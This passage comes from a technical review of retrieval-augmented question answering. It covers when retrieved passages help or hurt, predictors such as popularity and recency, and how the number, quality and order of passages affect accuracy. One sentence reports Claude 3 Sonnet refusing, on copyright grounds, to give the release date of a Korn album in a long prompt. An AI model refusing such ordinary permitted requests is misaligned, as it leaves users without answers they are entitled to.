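| Loss rate when retrieval succeeds | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Loss rate when retrieval fails | 68% | 31% | 12% |

For GPT-3, the break-even point would be about 92% if every passage contained the answer and about 6% if none did. The overall figure of 47% combines the two cases.

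Successful retrieval means different things in the two question sets, which affects the comparison. In the PopQA column, it means that the single passage contains the reference answer, while in IRB the five documents must include every gold document, so a "failed" retrieval may still supply the answer from another page. This probably explains much of the 53% and 54%. But on the same questions, GPT-4.1 lost right answers more than twice as often as GPT-5 when retrieval failed.

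On IRB questions without a false premise, GPT-5's accuracy rose from about 39% to 83% with retrieval. Combined with the table, these figures imply an overall loss rate between 3% and 12%, a correction rate between about 74% and 79%, and a break-even point between 87% and 96%. Few question sets are easy enough for a model to score above that point from memory.

On PopQA, Contriever was also less successful on the questions where GPT-3 needed help. It found the answer for about 63% of the questions that GPT-3 already answered correctly, but for only about 31% of those GPT-3 got wrong.

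A better retriever changes both the correction rate and the loss rate, even when the reader model stays the same. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, used a newer retriever, ColBERTv2, and found the answer in its top five passages for 67% of PopQA questions, compared with 42% for Contriever's single passage. If GPT-3 had kept the four rates in the table and the retriever had succeeded on 67% of both known and unknown questions, GPT-3's correction rate would have risen to about 51%, its loss rate would have fallen to about 27%, and its break-even point would have moved to about 65%. This projection is rough because it ignores any effect of reading five passages instead of one.

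In most of the PopQA examples the paper prints where retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, the retriever found a page about the wrong subject, as it did with the two Michael Shelleys. GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black*, then changed its answer to Noel Black when given a passage about an American director of that name. Retrieval can also correct an answer by accident. When asked which country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota, GPT-3 first answered France. It gave the right answer, the United States, after it was given a passage about a basketball player called Jonas Pierre.

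A few losses come from the scoring rule. Without retrieval, GPT-3 named both Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez as producers of *The Faculty*. With a retrieved passage, it named only Avellan, which was scored as wrong because the reference answer was Rodriguez.

When retrieval hurts, the model can also refuse to answer instead of answering wrongly. When GPT-5 read documents that lacked some of the gold evidence, it declined to answer 26.5% of IRB's questions and answered 18.1% wrongly. Llama 3.3 declined 52%. For many users a refusal does less harm than a false answer, but both lower accuracy equally.

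A passage can help a model answer correctly without making it more confident. *URAG* (2026) divided questions by whether a model answered them correctly without retrieval, then tested several retrieval methods on each group. On a set of health questions, retrieval raised accuracy on those the model had got wrong but did not change its measured uncertainty about them.

### Popular and obscure subjects

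A system needs a way to predict, before answering, whether its closed-book answer will be right. PopQA tests one possible predictor, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, across 16 kinds of fact such as occupation, director and place of birth. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that closed-book accuracy rose with page views for nearly all 16 kinds. The link was strongest in the largest models, which had learned many more facts about popular subjects but few about obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 scored 19% and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX scored 16%.

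GPT-3 answered questions about obscure subjects much more accurately with a retrieved passage than without one. On these questions, even a model with 2.7 billion parameters, using passages retrieved by Contriever, beat GPT-3 without retrieval. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval. It already answered many of those questions correctly, so retrieval had few errors to fix, and even an occasional misleading passage could spoil enough right answers to cancel the gain.

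A subject's popularity predicts a model's accuracy better for some kinds of fact than for others. Accuracy on "In what country is [subject]?" was high and barely related to page views, because models can often guess the country from the name. Occupations, authors and directors are harder to guess, and popularity predicted accuracy on them much better.

The experiment also tested GenRead, in which the model writes its own passages. These passages raised GPT-3's accuracy overall but did little for smaller models. GPT-3 still did much worse on obscure subjects, since a self-written passage adds no new facts. GenRead cost $3.25 per 1,000 questions, about as much as retrieval with Contriever ($3.08) and far more than closed-book answering ($0.46).

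Since the curves cross, a simple rule can use both routes. Adaptive Retrieval works as follows:

1. For each kind of fact, it takes a development set of questions with known answers and known page views.
2. It tries every possible popularity threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy when questions below it use retrieval and the rest do not.
3. It applies these thresholds to new questions.

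The experimenters set the thresholds on 75% of PopQA, tested them on the remaining 25%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The best combination, Contriever below the threshold and GenRead above it, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best policy that treated all questions alike. With BM25 as the retriever, GPT-3 used retrieval for only 40% of the questions, and skipping it for the rest cut costs. Models below 10 billion parameters gained little because their memory was rarely better than a retrieved passage, so retrieval was used for almost every question.

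The size of the benefit depends on the mix of questions. On EntityQuestions, a similar dataset with few popular subjects, the rule cut API costs by 15% but only matched the accuracy of always retrieving. The rule also requires the subject and the kind of fact to be identified, which PopQA's templates do but ordinary questions don't. Later methods mostly use signals from the model or the passages instead.

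### Counting the documents behind a fact

Page views are a substitute for how often a fact appears in the training text, which is harder to measure. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* estimated this directly for models whose training data is public. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a program counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are noisy. When the researchers checked 300 of these documents by hand, only a third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

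BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when around 10 documents in its training data mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which counts against the idea that these questions are simply harder. A training experiment gave more direct evidence that the number of relevant training documents matters. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web text, then trained a second copy after deleting every document that matched a sample of TriviaQA questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both did badly on questions that had few.

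Adding passages to the prompt removed much of this dependence. With a gold paragraph, the GPT-Neo models did best on the rarest facts, as people had. With three paragraphs from BM25, they beat their closed-book scores at every level of frequency and gained most on rare facts, whereas retrieval had hurt GPT-3 on the popular facts in PopQA. The GPT-Neo models probably avoided this loss because, with at most 20 billion parameters, they had memorized fewer correct answers for the passages to override.

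The paper also estimated that a model without retrieval would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match a strong retrieval system on rare questions, meaning those in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. Current models are much smaller than that, and the estimate now looks far too pessimistic.

### Rare facts about famous people

Page views cannot show whether a particular fact about a famous subject is obscure. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) built the WiTQA dataset to separate how well known a subject is from how well known a fact about it is. Its 14,837 questions cover 32 kinds of fact. For each question, it records how often facts about the subject appear in the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and how often those facts are of the kind the question asks about. Models' accuracy without retrieval rose steadily with both counts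 but unevenly with page views.

Maekawa and colleagues split the questions at the median of each count and compared how well models answered from memory with how well BM25 found the answer in one passage.

| This kind of fact about the subject | The subject itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| common | common | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 exceeded 80% from memory, and only small models needed passages |
| common | rare | The largest models matched or beat the retriever |
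| rare | common | The largest models again matched or beat the retriever, which found the answer for fewer than 60% of questions |
| rare | rare | Even GPT-4 recalled poorly, and passages generally helped |

Retrieval worked least well for rare facts about common subjects. When thousands of passages mention a person, the one that states a minor fact is hard to find. For example, without retrieval, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that George H.W. Bush attended Yale. When BM25 returned a passage about Bush's presidential library, which is on the Texas A&M University campus, GPT-3.5 answered Texas A&M instead.

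As in PopQA, the result depended largely on the passage. With each of the ordinary retrievers, on 82% to 89% of the questions, GPT-3.5 either answered correctly when the passage contained the answer or answered incorrectly when it didn't. In all four groups, GTR and BGE, two dense retrievers trained on questions about Wikipedia, found the answer more often than the models recalled it. The table therefore describes BM25 more than retrieval in general.

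According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), dense retrievers fall well behind BM25 on simple questions about named subjects and work best on subjects that were common in their training data. Retrieval still helps with rare subjects because, as subjects get rarer, a retriever's accuracy drops less steeply than a language model's memory does.

Maekawa and colleagues also tested a rule of retrieving documents only when both counts are low. It beat both constant retrieval and no retrieval, by 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4, and GPT-4 used retrieval for 27.7% of the questions.

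### Popularity and current models

Popularity still predicts what current models can answer, but the difference now comes mostly from recall rather than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages they sampled. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

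Reasoning before answering raised these figures by 11.3 and 20.1 points, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. An old popularity threshold would therefore trigger search too often for a model that reasons first.

Other recent results vary by model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata. GPT-5.4's answers about obscure subjects were less complete than its answers about well-known ones, but hardly less accurate. It supplied 24% of the known facts about the least documented subjects and 39% of those about the best documented, while the share of its statements that were correct stayed between 75% and 79%. For DeepSeek V3.2, that share rose with popularity from 51% to 63%.

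Even on PopQA, accuracy does not always fall as page views fall. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) divided the questions into quarters by popularity. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored lowest on the second quarter, at 26.85%, and did better on the rarest. The rarest quarter may include more questions with guessable answers, such as those about countries.

Retrieval narrows the gap in scores between well-known and little-known subjects but doesn't close it. *ADAM* (2025) tested models on biographical questions about people of differing fame. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored just over 20% on the least known people and 50% to 60% on the best known. Retrieval raised its scores to well above 70%, but only for people of medium or high popularity.

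Subject area has a similar effect. On IRB, GPT-5 correctly answered 58.2% of science and technology questions from memory, but only 29.8% of those about culture. With passages, it scored 85.5% and 80.9%, so its score on culture questions rose almost twice as much.

### Facts that changed after training

Recency is a clearer sign than popularity that retrieval will help. If an answer changed after a model's training ended, the model could not have learned the new one, so $C$ is close to zero. The loss term then nearly disappears, and the gain is close to the correction rate.

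*IRB* shows that retrieval helped GPT-5 more when the supporting documents postdated its September 2024 knowledge cutoff. On questions with documents from 2024, GPT-5 scored 48.4% closed-book and 81.4% with passages, a gain of 33 points. On questions with documents from 2025, it scored 30.4% closed-book and 83.5% with passages, a gain of 53 points.

A large gain from retrieval can still leave many errors. Kale rewrote 288 of the 783 questions to ask about the present, such as who runs a company now instead of who ran it in 2021. The answers to all 288 had changed after the models' cutoffs. With search, GPT-5 answered 71.4% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.2%, and two smaller models 68.4% and 60.8%. Most failures came from poorly worded queries or badly chosen sources. When Kale gave the four models results from a separate Google Search pipeline, they scored between 85.3% and 90.9%, which suggests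 that their own searches were the main weakness.

Search results can also be out of date, or too brief to show that a fact has changed. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, models gave an outdated answer 6.4% of the time when they relied on the short extracts in the search results, and 1.7% of the time when they opened a page. The models chose when to open a page, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

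A system can apply a recency rule only if it detects that a fact may have changed. Words such as "current" and "latest" help, but many questions about changeable facts contain no such cue.

### Questions and tasks with nothing to find

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that had answers but worse at declining those that did not. The paper gives the example of who will be president of the United States in 2075. A model without search may correctly say that nobody knows, but if it searches, it may find pages about politics and name someone. Models were considerably better at declining when the search results explicitly stated that the answer was unknown.

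A question can also rest on a false premise. *IRB* includes questions with a deliberately altered name, date, country or quantity, which the model should reject. Retrieved passages can help a stronger model notice the error but make a weaker one more likely to answer anyway. Adding passages raised GPT-5's rejection rate from 24% closed-book to 50.5%, but lowered GPT-4.1 mini's from 10% to 1.5%.

*SealQA* (2025) collected answerable questions for which searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful pages. Search still improved most models' accuracy on these questions, but simply pasting the results into the prompt could lower it. Unhelpful results hurt accuracy more than conflicting ones, perhaps because at least one of the conflicting results is often right.

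Retrieval helps little when the answer requires calculation. A document is unlikely to state the product of two arbitrary six-digit numbers, so the correction rate for such a question is close to zero. A page explaining a method might help a model that does not know it, but the model would still have to carry out the steps, and any other passage can only distract it.

In *LUCID* (2026), models judged whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were sound, with up to three retrieved examples of expert-rated steps from other solutions. Restricting the examples to solutions to the same problem raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.6%. Giving the model the earlier steps of the solution and no retrieved examples worked better than every version with retrieval.

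In ordinary conversation, a search tool seems to do little harm. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes comparing answers from models with search. They also tested these models in general chat, where most requests do not need a search, and found that people liked their answers at least as well as those of models without search. On requests that did need a search, models relying on memory did significantly worse. But these votes measure preference, and people may favour an answer with web sources whether or not it is more accurate.

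## How the number of passages changes the result

GPT-3 received one passage per question on PopQA, and the models tested on *IRB* received five documents. A developer could choose twenty or a hundred instead, and the number affects both the correction rate and the loss rate. With more passages, the prompt is more likely to contain the answer, but it also contains more text that doesn't help.

Recall rises more and more slowly as k grows, because a retriever ranks the most promising passages first. *LongRAG* (Jiang, Ma and Chen, 2024) reports a search of 22 million Wikipedia passages for answers to Natural Questions. The top passage contained the answer for 52% of the questions, the top 100 for 90% and the top 200 for 91%. Going from 100 to 200 passages doubled the length of the prompt and supplied a missing answer for little more than 1% of the questions.

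### Why accuracy can peak in the middle

Let $r(k)$ be recall@k, $u(k)$ the reader's accuracy when at least one of the k passages contains the answer, and $v$ its accuracy when none does. Overall accuracy is then

$$A(k) = r(k)\,u(k) + (1-r(k))\,v$$

The numbers in the following table are invented to show how the two effects combine. They assume that $v$ stays at 10%.

| k | Recall@k | Useful passages as a share of the prompt | Accuracy when the answer is present | Overall accuracy |
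|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 70% | 20% | 86% | 63.2% |
| 20 | 82% | 10% | 80% | 67.4% |
| 100 | 90% | 4% | 68% | 62.2% |

Going from 20 to 100 passages puts the answer in the prompt for another 8% of questions. The reader gets 68% of these right instead of 10%, which adds 4.6 points to overall accuracy. But its accuracy falls from 80% to 68% on the 82% of questions that already had the answer in the prompt, which subtracts 9.8 points. Overall accuracy therefore peaks at 20 passages in this example, although recall is still rising. If $u(k)$ had stayed at 80%, the reader would have scored 73% with 100 passages.

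### A reader trained on a hundred passages

Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, comes close to that steady reader. It starts from T5, which has an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it, and answers a question in three steps:

1. It attaches the question and the article's title to each passage, and the encoder turns each of these texts into vectors without seeing the others.
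2. It joins the vectors from all the passages into one long list.
3. The decoder writes the answer, drawing on the whole list for every token.

Encoding passages separately takes much less computation than encoding them as one text, because an encoder compares every token in a text with every other token. A hundred passages of 250 tokens require 625 million comparisons in each layer when encoded together, but 6.25 million when encoded separately. With separate encoding, the encoder's computation grows in proportion to the number of passages instead of its square. The decoder can still combine evidence from several passages because it attends to all of them at once.

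Going from 10 passages to 100 improved the accuracy of a smaller version of Fusion-in-Decoder by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA. Its accuracy was still rising at 100 passages, while most extractive readers of the time did best with 10 to 20. The larger 770-million-parameter version scored 51.4% on Natural Questions with 100 passages from DPR, compared with 44.5% for RAG. With passages from BM25, a weaker retriever, it scored 44.1%.

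Much of this steadiness came from training. Izacard and Grave trained each reader on thousands of questions paired with the passages DPR returned, so the reader could learn which passages to discount. They also trained readers on fewer passages per question and tested them on 100. A reader trained on 5 passages scored 37.8% on the Natural Questions development set, compared with 46.5% for one trained on 100. Training the 5-passage reader on 100 passages for another 1,000 steps, a tenth of the usual training steps, raised its score to 45.0%.

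A retriever's top 5 passages are better on average than its top 100, so changing the number of training passages normally also changes the share that are useful. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, varied the two separately and found that the share mattered far more. They gave each reader ten passages per question, of which one, two or three supported the answer. On test questions with one useful passage in ten, a reader trained on that mix scored 69.8%, while a reader trained with three useful passages scored 53.9%. On test questions with three useful passages, the first reader scored 88.6% and the second scored 93.0%.

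The readers' attention weights, which measure how much the decoder draws on each passage, suggest a reason. Akimoto and colleagues gave both readers 60 passages, three of them useful. In one of the upper layers, the reader trained on sets with one useful passage put 21.8% of its attention on those three, compared with 11.3% for the reader trained on sets with three. Training on poorer sets had made the reader more selective. Izacard and Grave's five-passage reader probably did badly with 100 because it had learned to rely too heavily on its passages.

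A prompted model such as GPT-3.5 has had no such training. It also reads the passages as one continuous text, so their order and total length can affect the answer, whereas their order has no effect in Fusion-in-Decoder.

### The rise and fall with prompted readers

The first problem seen with prompted readers was that their accuracy levelled off as passages were added. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 increasing numbers of Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions. Increasing the number from 20 to 50 improved accuracy by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude 1.3, even though the retriever's recall kept rising.

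Jin, Yoon and colleagues (*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, 2024) found that accuracy can also fall as more passages are added. They tested four models on Natural Questions: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model read passages retrieved by BM25 and by e5, a dense retriever. The top 40 passages contained the answer for 73% of questions with BM25 and 90% with e5.

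With the e5 retriever, every reader model's accuracy rose at first as the number of passages grew, then either levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or slipped a little. The larger declines therefore came with e5, the better retriever. The pattern was the same on PopQA, where recall@40 was 85% for e5 and 57% for BM25.

Part of the explanation is that e5 finds most of the answers early, so its later passages can add little. But the kind of irrelevant passage also matters. For Gemma-2-9B, Jin and colleagues measured precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant. Precision was higher with e5 at every k, yet accuracy fell further, so the number of irrelevant passages cannot explain the larger drop.

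In one experiment, three language models received a gold passage containing the answer to each question, plus a growing number of passages that did not contain it. The added passages were retrieved by e5, Contriever or BM25, or drawn at random. Because the gold passage was always present, any loss of accuracy came from the added passages. Accuracy generally fell as more were added, and it fell most with passages from e5, the strongest retriever. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but still lost accuracy with hard negatives, which are retrieved passages that seem relevant but lack the answer.

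This experiment also roughly controls for length. Twenty random passages are about as long as twenty hard negatives, so the difference in their effects must come mainly from content. But the experiment does not reproduce ordinary retrieval, where several passages may support the right answer.

### Training a prompted model to tolerate more passages

Training made Fusion-in-Decoder tolerant of poor passages, and it might do the same for models that read all the passages as one text. Jin and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer questions with retrieved passages in the prompt, including useless ones. The training questions came from a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics, a fact-checking set, Natural Questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They tested the models on nine other datasets, including TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA.

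The trained models beat the ordinary chat versions with retrieval on all nine, and their accuracy generally changed less as the number of passages grew. In most cases they also beat models trained on the same questions without passages and tested closed-book, so the gain didn't come only from learning more facts or the expected style of answer.

In a second version, the model wrote a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before answering. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the example paragraphs for training. This version worked even better, but it had to generate more text for every question.

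The number of passages used in training also affected the results. Gemma-2-9B has room for about 40 passages. Jin and colleagues trained it with either a fixed 10, 20 or 40 passages per question or a number that varied from 0 to 40 or from 20 to 40. Always using 40 gave the best results on Natural Questions, even when the test prompts contained fewer. Mixing passages from BM25 and e5 in training also helped, including with retrievers not used in training. A model trained only on BM25's passages transferred better to Contriever, and one trained only on e5's transferred better to BGE, so what a model learns about useless passages is partly specific to the retriever.

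### Prompts of up to 128,000 tokens

The smaller readers in Jin and colleagues' study could take in only a limited number of passages. Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, tested 20 models with prompts ranging from 2,000 tokens, enough for one 512-token passage, to about 128,000, enough for roughly 250. The questions came from Natural Questions, *FinanceBench* and a set about software from Databricks, which ran the study. A model graded the answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the three sets for five of the models.

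| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 58.2 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 67.1 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 (an early 2024 version) | 46.6 | 61.4 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 44.5 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 58.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 36.8 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 38.3 | 15.0 |

All five models improved greatly with the first few thousand tokens of retrieved text. The smallest Llama peaked at 4,000 tokens, and at 125,000 it scored less than half as high as it did with a single passage. GPT-4 and the largest Llama peaked at 16,000. GPT-4o held nearly steady from 16,000 onwards, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, kept improving up to 64,000. Leng and colleagues suggest that its reasoning protects it from misleading documents, but they did not test this.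 Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower than GPT-4o but stayed between 61% and 64% from 64,000 to 2 million tokens.

Some of the decline came from models failing to answer the question at all, which had little to do with choosing between passages. In long prompts, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused on copyright grounds, even when asked only for the release date of an album by the band Korn. DBRX, Databricks' own model, summarised the documents instead of answering, and Mixtral repeated a single Chinese character. Leng and colleagues suspect that developers had used mainly short prompts when training models to follow instructions and decline requests. If so, these failures reflect the training of 2024 models more than any general limit on the number of passages.

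### Fewer and longer units

A system can also change the size of the pieces it retrieves. Jiang and colleagues grouped linked Wikipedia articles into units of about 4,000 tokens or more, which reduced the collection from 22 million passages to 600,000 units. Encoders handle such long texts poorly. The top unit contained the answer for only 23.4% of questions when they represented each unit by one vector, compared with 71.7% when they used a different encoder and scored each unit by its best-matching 512-token piece.

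| Retrieved from Wikipedia for Natural Questions | Average length of the retrieved text | Answer present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 passage | 130 tokens | 52.2% |
| 100 passages | 14,000 tokens | 89.9% |
| 1 group of articles | 6,000 tokens | 71.7% |
| 4 groups | 25,000 tokens | 86.3% |
| 8 groups | 50,000 tokens | 88.5% |

Eight groups have nearly the same recall as 100 passages but contain more than three times as much text. LongRAG therefore reduces the number of items the retriever has to pick, but its advantage can't come from giving the reader less text. Jiang and colleagues argue that each of the hundred short passages could be a hard negative and is cut off from its surroundings, while a long unit keeps related text together.

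The results support retrieving longer units, up to a point. On *Qasper*, a set of questions about scientific papers, 100 passages of 200 tokens gave a token F1 of 22.6%, and one complete paper gave 26.3%. Adding more papers lowered the score, to 21.6% with ten. On a set of questions about longer documents from several fields, five whole documents did best, at 57.5%, compared with 51.3% for 100 passages.

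In a test of 200 questions from Natural Questions, accuracy also rose and then fell as more text was added. It peaked between 100 and 200 passages, between 5 and 10 whole articles, or between 4 and 8 groups. Jiang and colleagues put the best length at around 30,000 tokens for all three types of unit. This suggests that the total amount of text sets its own limit, although 200 questions give only a rough estimate.

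With four groups per question, GPT-4o scored 62.7% on Natural Questions without special training. Jiang and colleagues used a more lenient form of exact match, so the score can't be compared directly with Fusion-in-Decoder's 51.4%.

### Length without distraction

More passages make a prompt both longer and more distracting. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the two. They split short problems into the evidence needed to solve them and the question itself, then inserted filler between the two parts. The problems covered school mathematics, *MMLU* questions, programming, and a simple exercise in which the model adds up three of 50 listed numbers. They used three kinds of filler:

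- essays by the investor Paul Graham, which are real but irrelevant text
- blank spaces, which carry almost no information
- masked tokens, which the model cannot attend to at all, so that they only increase the distance between the evidence and the question

Du and colleagues also checked that the models could still find the evidence by asking them to repeat it word for word. When *MMLU* problems were extended to 30,000 tokens with essay text, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters repeated the problem perfectly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Across all the models and tasks, they report drops of 13.9% to 85%.

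Accuracy fell even with masked filler. The table gives the score without filler and the change in points after adding masked tokens.

| Model and task | No filler | 3,750 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding numbers | 97.0 | −11.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *MMLU* | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 |
| Mistral 7B, adding numbers | 66.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
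| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, *MMLU* | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |

Distance from the evidence isn't the whole cause either. When Du and colleagues put 30,000 blank spaces before the problem, so that the evidence was right next to the question, Llama's performance still fell by up to 20% and Mistral's by up to 17%. They connect these losses with an explanation from earlier work, that models see some token positions far more often than others during training.

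Larger models' scores fell much less. With 30,000 blank spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming, 1 on *MMLU* and none on addition. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. The exception was a Claude model that lost 67.6 points on *MMLU* but only about 6 on mathematics.

These tasks require a model to reason from its evidence, which is harder than copying a name from a passage, so the drops may be larger than they would be on simple factual questions. The filler was also long for retrieval, since 30,000 tokens is about 200 Wikipedia passages. Length alone can plausibly explain part of the decline when a small reader is given a long prompt. The content of the added passages is the more likely cause for a large reader, which fits the finding that Gemini 1.5 Pro tolerated random passages but not hard negatives.

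Du and colleagues' remedy is to shorten the prompt. The model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a test with many documents per question. The method only works when the model finds the right evidence.

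### Where the useful passage stands

The position of a passage in a long prompt can also matter. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 passages per question, only one of which contained the answer. They retrieved the other passages with Contriever, then changed only the position of the one containing the answer.

Accuracy was highest when the passage containing the answer was at the start or the end, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied by more than 20% depending on the position. It answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages. Versions of the same models with room for longer prompts did no better.

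Liu and colleagues ruled out training to follow instructions as the cause of the U-shaped curve, because a version of MPT-30B without that training showed the same curve with an even larger gap. Flan-UL2, which has an encoder like T5's, varied by only 1.9 points on prompts within its training length but developed a U-shaped curve on longer ones. Placing the question both before and after the passages barely changed the pattern.

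Retrievers usually list passages from best to worst, which leaves the second-best passage near the start but gives the favoured final places to the worst ones. Jin and colleagues' reordering method moves the best passages to both ends. If $d_i$ is the passage with rank $i$ out of $k$, its new position is

$$\text{position}(d_i)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{i+1}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is odd}\\[2ex] k+1-\dfrac{i}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is even}\end{cases}$$

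Reordering puts the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end, so six passages would appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. This requires no extra training. In tests with Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, it made almost no difference with few passages but consistently improved accuracy with many.

How much it helps to put the best passages at the start and end of the prompt depends on whether the model uses those positions better than the middle, and not all models do. *Lost in the Middle* found that the smallest Llama 2 model was biased only towards the end. In tests with up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally did best when the relevant text was near the end of the prompt, and often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. *Lost at the End* (2026) describes the opposite bias, towards the start, in models that handle images as well as text.

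Passages in the positions a model favours also have more effect on its answer, whether they are useful or misleading. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Cuconasu and colleagues that position makes little difference in realistic retrieval, because misleading passages also do more harm at the edges of the prompt. A strong retriever often ranks such hard negatives near the top, so reordering moves them to the ends along with the useful passages.

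Recent models show much weaker position effects. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents, placing the useful one in five different positions. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.2's gap is about ten of the 500 questions, so some of it may be chance. Gaps were often wider in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Most models still showed a faint U-shape in accuracy across positions, which flattened when DeepSeek's models reasoned before answering.

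This was an easier test than the original because Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random documents, while Liu and colleagues used passages a retriever had picked for their similarity to the question. The new results show that current models can find an obviously relevant document anywhere in a prompt of this size, but not how much position matters when all 20 documents seem relevant.

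### What sets the best number

The best k depends partly on how high the retriever ranks the text that contains the answer. Leng and colleagues used the same retriever on all three of their question sets. Five pieces of text contained the needed information for 99% of Natural Questions but only 29% of the *FinanceBench* questions. The Natural Questions search covered a small collection of 7,369 documents. Recall on *FinanceBench* kept rising until it reached 92% at 189 pieces, so a k of five would be far too low for those questions. Recall alone isn't enough to choose k, so a developer also has to measure the accuracy of the answers at several values, with the reader and retriever that the system will use.

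The number of passages worth retrieving also depends on how well the reader model handles useless text. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026) built readers small enough for a phone, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, which read documents compressed into a few vectors. These readers generally did best with only the top-ranked document. GPT-4o, by contrast, did almost as well with 125,000 tokens as with 64,000. For such a reader, the main reasons to retrieve fewer passages are cost and delay. Leng and colleagues calculated that, at 2024 prices, a single question with a 128,000-token prompt cost $0.32 with GPT-4o and $1.92 with o1-preview.

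Questions that combine several facts need more passages, because one missing fact is enough to prevent an answer. If a retriever found each of two necessary passages 80% of the time, independently, it would find both only 64% of the time. On HotpotQA, Jiang and colleagues found both gold documents among the top 2 for 30% of questions, among the top 100 for 75%, and among the top 200 for 80%. Recall therefore rose by about five points between 100 and 200 documents, compared with little more than one point on Natural Questions. Grouping linked articles helped, since the two documents a question needs often link to each other. Retrieving two groups found both gold documents for 56% of questions, and retrieving eight found both for 75%.

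## How the relevance of the passages changes the result

Recall@k counts a passage as a hit or a miss, but readers respond to finer differences. A passage can answer the question, narrow down the answer, resemble an answer without giving one, or be unrelated to the subject. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The table shows one passage of each grade for that question. The partial passage is invented, and the other three are paraphrased from the paper.

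| Grade | Content of the passage | What follows for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game | The owner was Lando Calrissian |
| Partial | Han Solo won the ship from another gambler | The owner was a gambler, but the name is missing |
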